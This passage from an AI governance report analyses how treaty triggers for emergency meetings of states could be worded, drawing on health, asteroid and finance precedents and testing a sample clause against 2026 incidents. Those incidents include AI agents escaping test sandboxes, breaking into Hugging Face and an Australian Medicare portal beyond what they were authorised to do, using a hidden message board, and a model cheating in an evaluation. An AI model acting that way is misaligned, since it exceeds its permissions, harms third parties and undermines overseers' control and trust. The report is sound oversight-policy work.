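
Drafters in health, astronomy and finance have faced this problem and tried four kinds of wording. Each has a track record, although they are imperfect models for an AI treaty because their triggers lead to notices, payments or expert advice rather than a meeting of states.

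### A list and a questionnaire

The International Health Regulations oblige nearly every government to notify the World Health Organization (WHO) of any event that may be a "public health emergency of international concern". The text in WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) includes a decision chart, Annex 2, which sorts events into three groups:

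- Governments must always report a case of smallpox, wild polio, SARS or a new subtype of human influenza.
- For cholera, pneumonic plague, yellow fever, Ebola and some other diseases, they must work through four questions.
- They must ask the same four questions about any other event of potential international concern, even if its cause is unknown.

The four questions are whether the event has a serious impact, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether it carries a significant risk of international spread, and whether it carries a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade. If at least two answers are yes, the government must notify the WHO within 24 hours of its assessment. Otherwise, it reassesses the event when it learns more.

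The list avoids scientific disputes about the worst known diseases, because one case of smallpox is enough to require notification and nobody has to predict an epidemic. The questions cover diseases that the drafters couldn't name. Gomez and colleagues based their rule for immediate escalation of AI incidents on the list. An AI treaty could list the theft of a leading model's weights as always notifiable, and use questions for events that nobody has foreseen.

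Officials do not always apply the chart's questions the same way. Haustein, Hollmeyer and colleagues asked the 193 national offices that report to the WHO whether they should notify it of ten invented events, and 142 replied (*Should this event be notified to the World Health Organization?*). For six events, 76% to 91% of the offices agreed that they should notify. For the other four, the most common answer had only 54% to 60% support. If 55% of offices would report an event and 45% would not, two offices chosen at random will disagree about half the time (2 × 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.495).

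About 64% of the offices also broke the two-out-of-four rule at least once, and on balance they reported less than their own answers required. The seven experts in the comparison group always followed it.

*Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases* (Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues, 2012) tested on 175 real events whether the chart picks out the right ones. One investigator applied the chart using only what people knew at the time, and three experts judged with hindsight which events had been of international concern. The chart flagged 44 of the 46 that had, but also 80 of the other 129, so about one in three flagged events was of international concern. That would be a good result for a duty to meet, because with the invented weights used earlier (1 for a needless meeting and 99 for a missed event), even a one-in-a-hundred chance that an event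 is serious justifies a meeting.

The investigator's answers matched the experts' retrospective judgments 96% of the time on travel and trade restrictions and 81% on international spread, but only 58% on whether an event was unusual and 50%, no better than chance, on whether it was serious. Part of the gap may arise because restrictions are rare, so "no" is usually correct. Even so, agreement was lowest on "serious", the word that AI incident laws rely on most.

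Politics probably causes more trouble than the wording. Anema, Druyts and colleagues surveyed 133 of the national offices for *Descriptive review and evaluation of the functioning of the International Health Regulations*, and 95% of those who answered the question found the chart useful. But 40% needed clearance from two or three people or offices before they could notify the WHO. In interviews, officials said they feared causing alarm, media attention and trade restrictions. Haustein and colleagues cite a WHO audit that found the offices were "not yet a major source of early information". In *A survey of International Health Regulations National Focal Points experiences*, only 5% admitted they had ever decided against notifying, and one gave the reason as "maybe fear of its impact". Officials have little reason to admit this, so the true share may be higher.

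The International Health Regulations offer a partial remedy that an AI treaty should copy. The WHO can act on reports from sources other than the government concerned, and a government asked to verify such a report must reply within 24 hours. With a similar rule for AI, a journalist or a hacked company could start the process even if the developer's government would prefer to wait.

### A numerical probability

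The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), a worldwide group of observers and modellers, warns the UN when an asteroid larger than roughly ten metres has more than a 1% chance of hitting Earth. *Near-Earth Object*, from the UN's disaster-risk office (UNDRR), describes the 1% level as a compromise between being too alarmist and warning too late.

The threshold appeared in a 2017 report to a UN committee, but no asteroid led to a formal warning until 2024 YR4 crossed it in January 2025. The table draws on three IAWN documents from 2025: *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032*, *20th Meeting of the Steering Committee* and *Final Notification*.

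| Date in 2025 | Chance of impact in 2032 | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 27 January | 1.2% | The estimate crosses the threshold |
| 29 January | 1.3% | IAWN notifies the UN's space office and a group of space agencies |
| 18 February | 3.1% | The estimate peaks |
| 21 February | Below 1% | IAWN keeps observing to confirm the fall |
| 24 February | 0.004% | IAWN issues the all-clear |

The chance of impact rose before it fell because new observations narrowed the range of possible paths while Earth was still within it. IAWN had warned governments in January that the figure might reach tens of percent but would more likely fall back below 1%. In early February it decided that it would write again if the chance passed 10%, fell below 1%, or was still above 1% when the asteroid became too faint to see. Governments therefore knew what to expect. A threshold of 1% is supposed to produce many alarms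 about asteroids that turn out to miss Earth.

A full session would have been a poor response because, under the 43-day timetable from the Halden example, it would have been due by 11 March, fifteen days after the all-clear. An AI treaty with a sensitive threshold needs a rule for cancelling a session when new evidence removes the reason for it.

The network's partners have further thresholds for costlier steps. UNDRR says preparations on the ground should begin when an asteroid larger than 20 metres has more than a 10% chance of impact within 20 years. The space agencies' advisory group, SMPAG, starts planning missions at a 1% chance of impact within 50 years if the object is larger than 50 metres. Astronomers put 2024 YR4 at 40 to 90 metres, so it was uncertain whether it met SMPAG's size threshold, and the numerical rule left some room for judgement. The group's steering committee met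 by video two days after the warning and decided it was too early to act.

This wording works because astronomers share their observations and agree on the laws of motion. Three centres calculated the asteroid's orbit, compared their answers and looked for the sources of any differences. No comparable model exists for the chance that an AI system will cause a catastrophe. If a treaty required a meeting when that chance passed 1%, the panel would have to rely on its members' opinions, so the choice of members would largely decide the result. Probabilities are more useful in an AI treaty when testers can measure them, such as the share of runs in which a model completes a simulated attack.

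### A formula fixed in advance

In 2017 the World Bank sold bonds to help poor countries pay for their response to a pandemic. Investors earned high interest but would lose some or all of their money if an outbreak met certain conditions. For coronaviruses and Ebola, the conditions included a minimum number of deaths, at least 20 deaths in a second country, continued growth in cases, and a wait of 12 weeks from the start of the outbreak.

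The Ebola outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018 killed more than 2,200 people, but the bonds paid nothing because nearly all the deaths were in one country. For COVID-19, the firm that checked the bonds' payout conditions confirmed in mid-April 2020 that the outbreak had met them. That was about eleven weeks after the WHO declared an international emergency. The bonds and related contracts paid out about $196 million, but by then the virus had spread around the world.

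The formula worked as written. Its drafters had to protect investors from losing money over a minor outbreak, so they required every condition to hold at once. A convening trigger doesn't need to protect investors, so its drafters could leave out the waiting period and the requirement for deaths in a second country. But the Ebola case shows how a condition that looks like a sensible sign of international importance can exclude the kind of disaster the scheme was meant for.

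### Expert judgement

Annex 2 determines which events governments must report. The WHO's Director-General decides whether an event is an international emergency after consulting the government concerned, and must take the chart into account along with other evidence. If the Director-General and the government can't agree within 48 hours, the Director-General asks an Emergency Committee for its view. The Director-General chooses the committee's members from a roster of experts, and they should include at least one nominee of an affected country. That country may present its case but can't ask for a postponement. The committee only advises the Director-General, who makes the final determination.

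The procedure has produced mixed results. The committee split on whether COVID-19 was an emergency when it met on 22 and 23 January 2020, and the Director-General did not declare one until 30 January. During the Congolese Ebola outbreak, the committee advised against a declaration at three meetings before supporting one in July 2019. In July 2022, members opposed declaring an emergency for mpox by nine to six, but the Director-General declared one anyway.

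Expert judgement was slow in the first two cases, but the bond formula triggered eleven weeks later still for COVID-19 and never triggered for the Ebola outbreak. The mpox decision suggests that a split among experts need not prevent a decision if one person has clear authority to make it. The disadvantage is that governments know exactly whom to lobby. The regulations set no deadline for the committee to meet or for the Director-General's final decision, but an AI treaty could easily add both deadlines.

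### Finke's four tests

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, offers a way to compare these options. He considers a treaty that caps training compute, and asks what condition should allow the parties to raise the cap. He judges each candidate condition by four tests:

- **Accuracy:** does the condition capture the real level of risk, even when companies or governments try to manipulate it?
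- **Verifiability:** is it clear when the condition holds, and can the parties produce evidence that all of them trust?
- **Preservation of sovereignty:** do states keep enough freedom to act on their own assessment?
- **Precedent:** has a similar condition worked in earlier treaties?

Finke thinks more accurate conditions are generally harder to verify. The parties can all see when a five-year time limit has expired, but they can't tell from the date whether AI has become safe. A condition based on progress in safety research is much closer to what they care about, but researchers may dispute whether the progress is enough. He therefore rates the time limit low on accuracy and high on verifiability, and progress in preparedness high on accuracy and medium on verifiability.

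The same trade-off applies to Halden. "The model could cause a catastrophe" describes the parties' real concern, but no test can confirm it. "The developer used more than 10^26 FLOP" is much easier to check but is weak evidence of danger. "The model took over five of 20 test networks" lies between them. Its meaning is clear, but a rival government may still doubt that Halden ran the test honestly.

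Finke ranks the criteria for a trigger that relaxes a cap in the order accuracy, sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. Accuracy comes first because a false positive would remove a safeguard. When a trigger instead obliges the parties to meet, a false positive leads to a needless meeting, so they can accept a cruder condition as long as it rarely misses a real danger. They can also put more weight on verifiability, because a long argument over whether the condition holds would defeat the purpose.

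Sovereignty should also be less of an obstacle, since a government can attend a session and still reject every proposal. The duty to share information intrudes on sovereignty more than the meeting does.

The incentive to manipulate the condition is also reversed. Companies would want to satisfy a condition that lifts a cap, but would usually want to avoid one that requires governments to meet about their model. The parties should therefore be suspicious of evidence that looks too good when applying a relaxation condition, but worry more about missing evidence when applying a convening trigger.

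The next table applies the four tests to a duty to meet.

| Wording | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List and questionnaire | Few missed events, many false alarms | High for the list, low for words such as "serious" | High, since governments answer the questions | Long use, but mainly for notices |
| Numerical probability | Good for measured rates, poor for opinions about catastrophe | High if several teams can repeat the calculation | High | One real asteroid warning, handled well |
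| Fixed formula | Poor when events differ from those the drafters imagined | Very high | Medium, since nobody can make an exception | Late or absent payouts |
| Expert judgement | Potentially the highest | Low, since outsiders can't check a judgement | Depends on who chooses the experts | Mixed, but better than the formula |

No option in the table is best on every test, but the list has the strongest case as a starting point. It is easy to verify, has a reasonable precedent, and needs experts mainly for the events it leaves out.

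### Standards of proof

Whichever wording the parties choose, they must also say how sure someone has to be that the trigger has been met. The health regulations use two standards. A government must report an event that *may* constitute an emergency, while the Director-General decides whether it *does*. Similarly, judges at the International Criminal Court can issue an arrest warrant on "reasonable grounds to believe" that someone committed a crime, but need proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict.

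Suppose the question is whether Halden's model can attack well-defended hospitals without human help, and the panel's five experts put the probability at 3%, 15%, 40%, 60% and 90%. The phrases in the table have no agreed numerical meaning, so the values in the second column are invented.

| Standard | Probability an expert needs | Experts who say yes | Who bears the burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Has been shown" | 95% | 0 of 5 | Whoever wants the meeting |
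| "Reasonable grounds to believe" | 33% | 3 of 5 | Whoever wants the meeting, but specific facts are enough |
| "Cannot be ruled out" | 1% | 5 of 5 | The developer and its government |

The experts disagree widely about the danger, but they all agree on whether the highest and lowest standards are met. They split only over "reasonable grounds", which is therefore the standard that most needs a voting rule. Under that standard, the parties meet if the rule requires a majority but not if it requires unanimity.

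"Has been shown" is a poor standard for a trigger that obliges parties to meet. The developer holds most of the evidence and could prevent a meeting by withholding it. If experts are divided, the capability has not been shown, so their dispute becomes a reason not to meet. The standard is better suited to a lasting restriction on a developer.

Under a "reasonable grounds to believe" standard, the government or panel that wants a meeting has to point to specific evidence, such as a test result or a server log. The developer can then offer an innocent explanation. The standard protects companies from meetings based on rumours without requiring a finished investigation.

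A trigger worded "cannot be ruled out", the phrase OpenAI used when it first warned about Astra, puts the burden of proof on those who know the model best. Disagreement among experts favours a meeting, since a danger that two out of five take seriously has not been ruled out. But almost nothing can be ruled out completely, because a developer can't prove that its model has no hidden abilities. A hostile government could use the phrase to demand a meeting on any new product. The treaty should therefore apply this standard only after a definite event, such as a model scoring above an early-warning threshold.

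A treaty could reasonably use "cannot be ruled out" as the standard for alerts and consultations, and "reasonable grounds to believe" for extraordinary sessions. If a developer refused to give the panel the access it needed, the lower standard should apply to the session too. Otherwise, developers with the most to hide could avoid a session by denying access.

### Drafting devices

The simplest way to avoid a scientific dispute is to leave the disputed term out. Washington and Beijing couldn't even agree on whether to describe their dialogue as being about "super intelligence", and a treaty that required a meeting when superintelligence was "imminent" would invite the same argument just when the parties needed to meet. Drafters can instead name observable events, such as a model completing a standard simulated attack, a developer declaring that a model has reached the top level in its framework,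 or an agent entering a computer system without the owner's consent.

Each of these proxies will miss something. The usual solution is to list several indicators and say how many must be met. Suppose there are four, and each has a 60% chance of picking up a real danger and a 5% chance of a false alarm in a given period. If they are independent, the rule for combining them makes a large difference:

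| Indicators required | Chance of detecting a real danger | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of four | 97% | 19% |
| Any two of four | 82% | 1.4% |
| All four | 13% | Almost zero |

The pandemic bonds required every condition to hold, as in the last row of the table. Annex 2 uses the rule in the middle row for its questions and the one in the top row for its list of diseases. An AI treaty could also use both rules, requiring one indicator for an alert and two for a session. Indicators that come from the same source give much less protection than the table shows, because a developer that hides one test result can hide four. The list should therefore include some indicators that victims, cloud providers or government testers would see first.

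Graded levels let the parties agree to meet even when they disagree about how bad an event is. The 2024 amendments to the health regulations added a "pandemic emergency" level above the existing one. The definition covers a disease that has spread widely or "is at high risk of" doing so, so the Director-General need not wait until it has spread. An AI treaty could use similar wording for a model that has crossed a threshold or is at high risk of crossing it before the next scheduled meeting.

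A treaty can also make meetings the default, so that the secretariat sets a date as soon as an indicator is met and the session goes ahead unless the panel objects. The World Trade Organization uses a comparable rule for its dispute panels, whose reports take effect unless the members agree by consensus to reject them or one side appeals. The meeting then takes place even if the panel is split, short of members or under pressure, any of which would prevent a meeting that needed the panel's approval. A government therefore gains nothing by delaying the panel.

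Finally, the parties can put the thresholds in an annex that they can revise more easily than the treaty itself, but they would still need a quick procedure. On 1 June 2024, states agreed to add clusters of severe respiratory disease of unknown cause to the Annex 2 chart. The change took effect for most of them on 19 September 2025, 475 days later. If time horizons kept doubling every 129 days, they would grow nearly thirteenfold in that time. For AI, a technical body could propose a new threshold that took effect after 60 days unless, say, a third of the parties objected.

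Finke suggests a related approach for relaxing a cap. The treaty would create an organisation to work out the conditions, and the parties would later accept or reject its proposals. This would be risky for a convening trigger, because the treaty might have none during the years of drafting. The parties could instead adopt a provisional list at the start and ask the technical body to improve it. The health regulations also require study of how well Annex 2 works, a duty that led to the study by Haustein and colleagues, and the treaty should include a similar one. Anyone can test a draft trigger with little effort by sending ten invented AI events to officials in every country that might sign and asking which ones would require a meeting.

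### Automatic triggers and expert determination

Supporters of automatic triggers can argue that the parties should choose the rule before anyone knows whose company it will affect. Once a model belongs to a particular country, any dispute about its test results also involves that country's interests. Under an automatic rule, there is no decision to lobby over, and a small state can rely on the treaty without powerful friends. Automatic triggers are also fast. IAWN sent its warning two days after the asteroid crossed the threshold, while the WHO's experts needed a second meeting for COVID-19 and a fourth for Ebola. Officials who had discretion under Annex 2 tended to use it to report less.

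The argument for expert determination is that AI changes too quickly for any list to stay accurate. A developer can train a model to stay just below a threshold, or stop running a test that has become inconvenient. A model can also cheat, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in METR's evaluation, so its score depends mostly on how the testers treat the cheating. An automatic rule would use whichever score the treaty specified, even if an expert could see that it meant very little. Experts can also respond to dangers the list omits, which may be the most important ones.

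Both arguments are good, but they concern different mistakes. Automatic rules keep people from ignoring a danger they don't want to see, while experts can catch dangers that the rules miss. A two-step design is meant to provide both benefits. When an indicator is met, the alert goes out automatically and the secretariat sets a date for a session. The panel then has ten days to examine the evidence and may cancel the session.

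The results depend heavily on how easily the panel can cancel a session. Suppose an AI treaty's automatic step performed as well as Annex 2 did on the 175 events, catching 44 of 46 real dangers and raising 80 false alarms, and that each of the panel's five experts is right 80% of the time, independently of the others. The last two columns weight a missed event at 99, as before, and a needless session at two different values.

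| Design | Needless sessions | Missed events | Total cost if a needless session costs 1 | Total cost if it costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic step only | 80 | 2.0 | 278 | 998 |
| Three of five experts can cancel | 4.6 | 4.5 | 455 | 497 |
| Four of five experts can cancel | 21 | 2.3 | 248 | 437 |

Cancelling by simple majority removes nearly all the needless sessions but more than doubles the number of missed events. If needless sessions are a small burden, the parties would do better with no panel. Requiring four votes to cancel gives the lowest figure in both columns, because four experts are unlikely to all overlook a real danger.

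These figures probably overstate how well the panel would perform, because experts who read the same logs tend to make the same mistakes, and a model that deceives one may deceive all five. Annex 2 also drew on decades of knowledge about disease, so an automatic AI trigger might at first miss many more events than Annex 2 did. Both problems strengthen the case for making cancellation difficult and for letting the panel call a session over an event that meets no listed indicator. A simple majority should be enough to call such a session, since the worst likely result is a needless meeting.

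One weakness of the two-step design is that governments will fight over the panel's membership. The WHO's practice of including a nominee from the affected country seems right for AI, because that expert can explain the evidence and reassure a nervous government. Under a four-vote rule, the nominee could neither cancel a session alone nor stop the other four members from cancelling one. The treaty should allow at most one member per country and name substitutes in advance so that a resignation can't delay the determination.

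## A sample clause tested on the events of 2026

These drafting choices are easier to judge in an actual clause tested against the events of 2026. The clause below is this report's own illustration. No government has proposed it, and a treaty lawyer would want to rewrite most of it.

> **Extraordinary sessions**
>
> 1. The secretariat shall convene an extraordinary session when the responsible body finds reasonable grounds to believe that:
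>
> (a) a developer or AI safety institute has declared that AI has reached a top-level dangerous capability listed in Annex 1, or has said that it cannot rule this out;
>
> (b) a developer has committed chips to a training run that it expects to exceed 10^26 FLOP;
>
> (c) an AI agent, acting outside the scope its operator authorised, has entered a computer system in another country without the owner's consent; or
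>
> (d) a measure of capability listed in Annex 2 is at least one doubling above the trend set there.
>
> 2. A developer or institute that learns of such facts shall notify the responsible body within three days. The owner of a system that an agent has entered may also notify the body.
>
> 3. The session shall open within 30 days of the finding. If the body misses its deadline, the 30 days run from that deadline.
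>
> 4. A later statement about the same capability at the same developer does not require a second session.

Annex 1 would set the treaty's own levels for cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and AI that speeds up AI research. If a model completes a standard simulated cyberattack once, the testers "cannot rule out" the top level for cyberattacks. For AI research, the level is a doubling of the pace at which capabilities improve. Annex 2 would use METR's 50% time horizon, starting from Claude Opus 4.6 (12 hours on 5 February 2026) and doubling every 129 days.

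| Trigger | Responsible body | Deadline after notice | Session opens by |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Capability | Panel of five testers from different countries | 10 days | Day 43 |
| (b) Compute | The secretariat's compute office, using two independent estimates | 5 days | Day 38 |
| (c) Intrusion | AI safety institute of the country whose system the agent entered | 5 days | Day 38 |
| (d) Trend | The treaty's testing body, which must confirm the jump on a second measure | 21 days | Day 54 |

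The affected country's institute rules on intrusions because it can read the victim's logs. The compute office needs less time than the panel because it has no model to test.

### Eight events

The next table applies two versions of the clause. The broad version is the text above. The strict version requires a declared level under the capability trigger and confirmed severe harm under the intrusion trigger, and leaves the other two triggers unchanged.

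The third column gives the earliest date on which, according to the public record, a developer, institute or victim had the facts and could have passed them on. Where the record gives only a month, the table uses the last day of that month.

| Event | Trigger | Earliest the body could have known | Broad: session opens by | Strict: session opens by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview completes a simulated network attack | Capability | 30 April | 12 June | No session |
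| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | Intrusion | 20 July | 27 August, if any system was abroad | No session |
| Anthropic models enter three organisations' systems | Intrusion | 30 July | 6 September, if any system was abroad | No session |
| Astra's cyber capability | Capability | 7 August (declared 1 September) | 19 September | 14 October |
| OpenAI restarts its largest paused training run | Compute | 28 August | 5 October, if over 10^26 FLOP | 5 October, if over 10^26 FLOP |
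| AI speeds up research at Anthropic | Capability | 31 August (declared 10 November) | 13 October | 23 December |
| OpenAI agent enters Australia's Medicare portal | Intrusion | 10 September | 18 October | No session |
| METR publishes a time horizon for Astra | Trend | 20 November | No session | No session |

The row on Anthropic's research needs explaining because the company's statements are hard to reconcile at first sight. Its private risk report in August called a more than twofold speed-up plausible, which is enough for "cannot rule out". Anthropic's public *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, released on 1 September, was calmer, describing the model's effect on research as "in line with current trends". METR's study, published on 5 November, gave a range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

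On 9 November, Anthropic said in the system card for Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold. A day later, it told investors in an amended prospectus that the company had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026) argues in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, because the first is about a single model and the second is about the direction of the company's research. Mowshowitz is more critical in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, and thinks the threshold had already been met by November. Anthropic's own estimate was a speed-up of 1.88 (95% interval 1.62 to 2.28), and 32 of 100 recalculations came out at two or more.

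Under the strict version, Anthropic's declaration triggers a session only because the sample clause refers to "AI" reaching a level. If the clause referred to "a model", the declaration would not have counted, because the company maintained that none of its released models had reached that level.

### Why the trend trigger stayed quiet

METR's new measurements came from Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that they put models such as Astra at about a working week, or roughly 40 hours. Astra's release came 210 days after that of Opus 4.6, so the jump is

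*J* = log₂(40 / 12) − 210 / 129 = 1.74 − 1.63 = 0.11

Astra was almost exactly on trend, and would have needed a horizon of about 74 hours to meet the trigger. The comparison is rough because METR had added much longer and more open-ended tasks since it tested Opus 4.6 (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). The new tasks could have moved the estimate in either direction.

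The result would have been very different if Annex 2 had used Anthropic's own capability index. On that index, the company made as much progress between October 2025 and October 2026 as would have taken 1.9 years at its earlier rate. That put it nearly 11 months ahead of trend, well over the 129 days the sample clause requires. But the calculation includes unreleased models, so no outsider could have made it at the time.

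Progress looked much slower on real work inside OpenAI. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds that the length of task the company's models completed there 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than projections from METR's chart implied. Of three reasonable measures, then, one would trigger a session, one would not, and one suggests that the trend itself is too steep. The parties would have to choose a measure before knowing which governments it would favour.

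### Counting the meetings

In the grouped count, events with the same cause trigger one session if they come to light within 90 days of each other. The intrusions fit this rule. *How Cos. Using AI Agents Can Avoid Protected Data Incidents* (Carlson, 2026) describes agents that entered outside systems, including the Medicare service, during training or evaluation, so the common cause is a test environment that failed to contain them. Mythos Preview and Astra stay separate because they are 99 days apart.

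| Version | Sessions that the public record supports | Sessions if every unknown fact pointed to a meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Strict, with or without grouping | 2 | 3 |
| Broad, each event separately | 4 | 9 |
| Broad, grouped by cause | 4 | 5 |

The count of nine treats Anthropic's three intrusions as separate events. Google's intrusion in May, which is not in the table of events, could be a tenth. Under the other rule, it would join the group instead.

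Four sessions in eight months is a real burden, but two of them would have been due on 13 and 18 October, and a sensible secretariat would have combined them. With two more sessions than under the strict version, the parties would have discussed the attack capabilities of Mythos Preview in June and the Australian breach in October. They would also have met 25 days earlier about Astra and 71 days earlier about Anthropic's research.

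With a yearly conference on 1 December, the parties would have waited 215 days to discuss Mythos Preview, 116 days to discuss Astra and 82 days to discuss the Medicare breach. With a conference every 1 April, they would have waited 237 days to discuss Astra. Even the strict version does better than a yearly conference, but its session on Astra would have opened 41 days after the release began, and it would not have called a session over an agent inside a foreign government's computers.

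The grouping rule can work against a country that learns it is a victim only after the parties have met. Suppose some of the Hugging Face systems were abroad, so that the parties met on 27 August about badly isolated tests. Australia would have learned two weeks later that its own portal had been affected, and the rule would have denied it a new session. A country in that position should probably be able to reopen the matter, at least with a consultation.

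Grouping by cause also requires knowing the cause. The security company Manifold compiled 59 publicly reported cases, from July 2025 to September 2026, in which agents took harmful actions that their operators had not intended. According to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*, only 24% of the disclosures fully explained the root cause, and 12% named the exact model and version. A panel that relied on public statements would have to guess at least part of the cause in about three-quarters of these cases. As a security vendor, Manifold has some interest in a long list but no obvious reason to understate how much companies disclosed.

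### Facts that are not public

Nobody outside the companies can apply the compute trigger to 2026. OpenAI disclosed that it had paused and restarted its largest planned run, but not how many FLOP the run would take. The FLOP counts for the training runs behind Astra and Mythos 5.2 are also undisclosed. If all the leading developers passed 10^26 FLOP several times that year, the compute trigger could have led to more sessions than the other three triggers combined.

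The intrusion trigger depends on where the affected computers were, which companies have rarely disclosed. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) lists 41 Hugging Face production servers on which agents ran code, an account at an unnamed "Organization 1", and a customer's application on the hosting service Modal. It gives no country for any of them. Since OpenAI and Hugging Face are American companies, the year's best-known AI incident might not have obliged the parties to meet.

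That would be a poor result, and it would repeat the flaw that kept the pandemic bonds from paying out for Ebola. Whether an attack crosses a border can depend on where a company rents its servers. A better clause would drop the border requirement for intrusions above a certain size, or let the responsible body treat any intrusion over the open internet as international unless the logs show otherwise.

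The capability trigger has a subtler gap, because it depends on what companies choose to write. Anthropic said on 1 September that Mythos 5.1 fell short of the company's top biological level, but it made this judgement "with some uncertainty". A strict reader would say the company had ruled the level out, but a nervous government would disagree and ask for a fifth session under the broad version. To avoid this argument, the panel should ask the developer a direct yes-or-no question and record the answer.

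Some of these gaps would be smaller for a treaty body than for the public. The UK AI Security Institute and METR were among those who tested Mythos 5.2 before its release, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). If the institute had had the right to share its findings, it could have notified the panel without waiting for Anthropic's system card.

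### Late reports

In three of the eight cases, the facts would have met the broad version's threshold early, but slow disclosure would have delayed the session by two to three months. The table compares when a session would have been due after a prompt report with when it would have been due if the process had started when outsiders learned the facts.

| Event | Due after a prompt report | Due after the actual disclosure | Delay |
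|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic intrusions (if abroad) | 7 June | 6 September | 91 days |
| Medicare portal | 26 July | 18 October | 84 days |
| Research speed-up at Anthropic | 13 October | 18 December | 66 days |

For the intrusions, "prompt" means on the day of the event, or by the end of April for Anthropic's. The public record does not show when either developer first noticed. The Australian case is the clearest because the agent indisputably crossed a border. It bypassed controls on a statistics portal and reached non-public files, though there was no sign that it had reached patient records, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Bypassed Australian Medicare Portal Controls to Access Non-Public Files* (2026).

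These delays are typical. In Manifold's cases, the median time from an agent's first harmful action to disclosure was 70 days. Halving the 30 days for opening a session would save 15 days, while getting a typical incident reported within three days would save 67.

The Hugging Face case is more complicated, because OpenAI had warnings well before the attack. Its technical report says an internal team saw agents reach the internet without permission around 26 May. A security alert on 27 June led staff to a hidden message board the agents were using, and the staff on call advised there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal software server. Cyber evaluations resumed two days later, and the intrusion into Hugging Face's production systems began on 11 July.

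If the clause had covered any unauthorised escape to the internet, a report on 26 May would have required a session by 3 July, eight days before the intrusion. This is the most attractive result in the exercise, but also the most suspect because it benefits from hindsight. OpenAI acknowledges, also with hindsight, that some early signals could have led to a faster response. But few people who saw an agent browse the web in May would have wanted a meeting of ministers. An alert between safety institutes would have been proportionate and might have been enough to prompt someone to ask what the agents were doing.

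After the attack, OpenAI and Hugging Face each held part of the evidence. According to the timeline in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether it had been affected by the breach. On 20 July the companies compared the stolen credentials each had found and realised they were investigating the same incident. A body that received reports from both developers and victims could make such matches routinely.

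That body would also need the right to set the scope of its own inquiry. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, which left out the warnings from May and June.

### Criminals, export controls and broken codes

The sample clause covers only agents that exceed what their operators authorised. Without that limit, it would also apply to criminals who use agents as tools, and there were several such cases by the end of the year. *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator* (Townsend, 2026) describes an agent that allegedly logged in to a system, found a vulnerability and reached personal data. *Chainalysis Warns Customers After "Offensive Agentic" Security Incident* (Infosecurity Magazine) reports that an outside attacker used agents to get into a blockchain analytics company's internal tools. In December,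 the AI company Perplexity disclosed that it had blocked an autonomous agent, while related attacks obtained cloud credentials at two other companies (*Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies*, The Hacker News, 2026).

Police and existing cybercrime agreements are better suited to most of these cases. However, a victim often can't tell at first whether a criminal sent the agent or a developer lost control of it. Hugging Face called the police because it wrongly assumed that a criminal had sent the agent. When the operator is unknown, the responsible body should send an alert at once but start the process for a session only when it has some evidence of who ran the agent.

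Some important events met none of the four triggers. In June, the US government placed Claude Fable 5 under export controls three days after its release (Willison, 2026, *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*). This was among the strongest steps any government took against a model in 2026, and other countries had an obvious interest in the reasons. A fifth trigger for emergency government action would have covered that step, but it would also give governments a reason to hesitate before acting.

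The second gap is harder to fill. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that three US agencies issued a joint statement on recent advances in cryptography and cybersecurity, and that the government and eight large technology companies were urging a rapid move to encryption that quantum computers can't break. The facts were still unclear when he wrote. He took the episode as a warning that AI will gain abilities nobody has thought to list, which is a fair criticism of Annex 1. The only remedy would be the panel's power to call a session over an unlisted event.

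### Hindsight and changed behaviour

The clause does well on the events of 2026 partly because it was written with knowledge of them. Few drafters in March would have included a trigger for runaway agents in foreign computers, and the rule about a single completed attack seems well chosen because a model completed three. A fairer test would be to fix the wording now and apply it to the events of 2027.

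Eight hand-picked events also can't show how many sessions the clause would trigger in a normal year, or how many dangers it would miss. The table contains only events that someone disclosed, nearly all of them at two American companies.

The largest uncertainty is how developers would behave under the clause. Some of the intrusions might not have happened, because a company that expects governments to discuss its accidents has more reason to isolate its tests. Legal duties can also make companies more candid. Anthropic made its plainest statement about its research threshold in a stock-market filing, where a company can be liable for misleading investors. But OpenAI's warning about Astra on 7 August, which gives the broad version its 25-day advantage, was voluntary. If the words "cannot rule out" had obliged dozens of governments to meet, OpenAI's lawyers might have advised it to word the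 warning differently.
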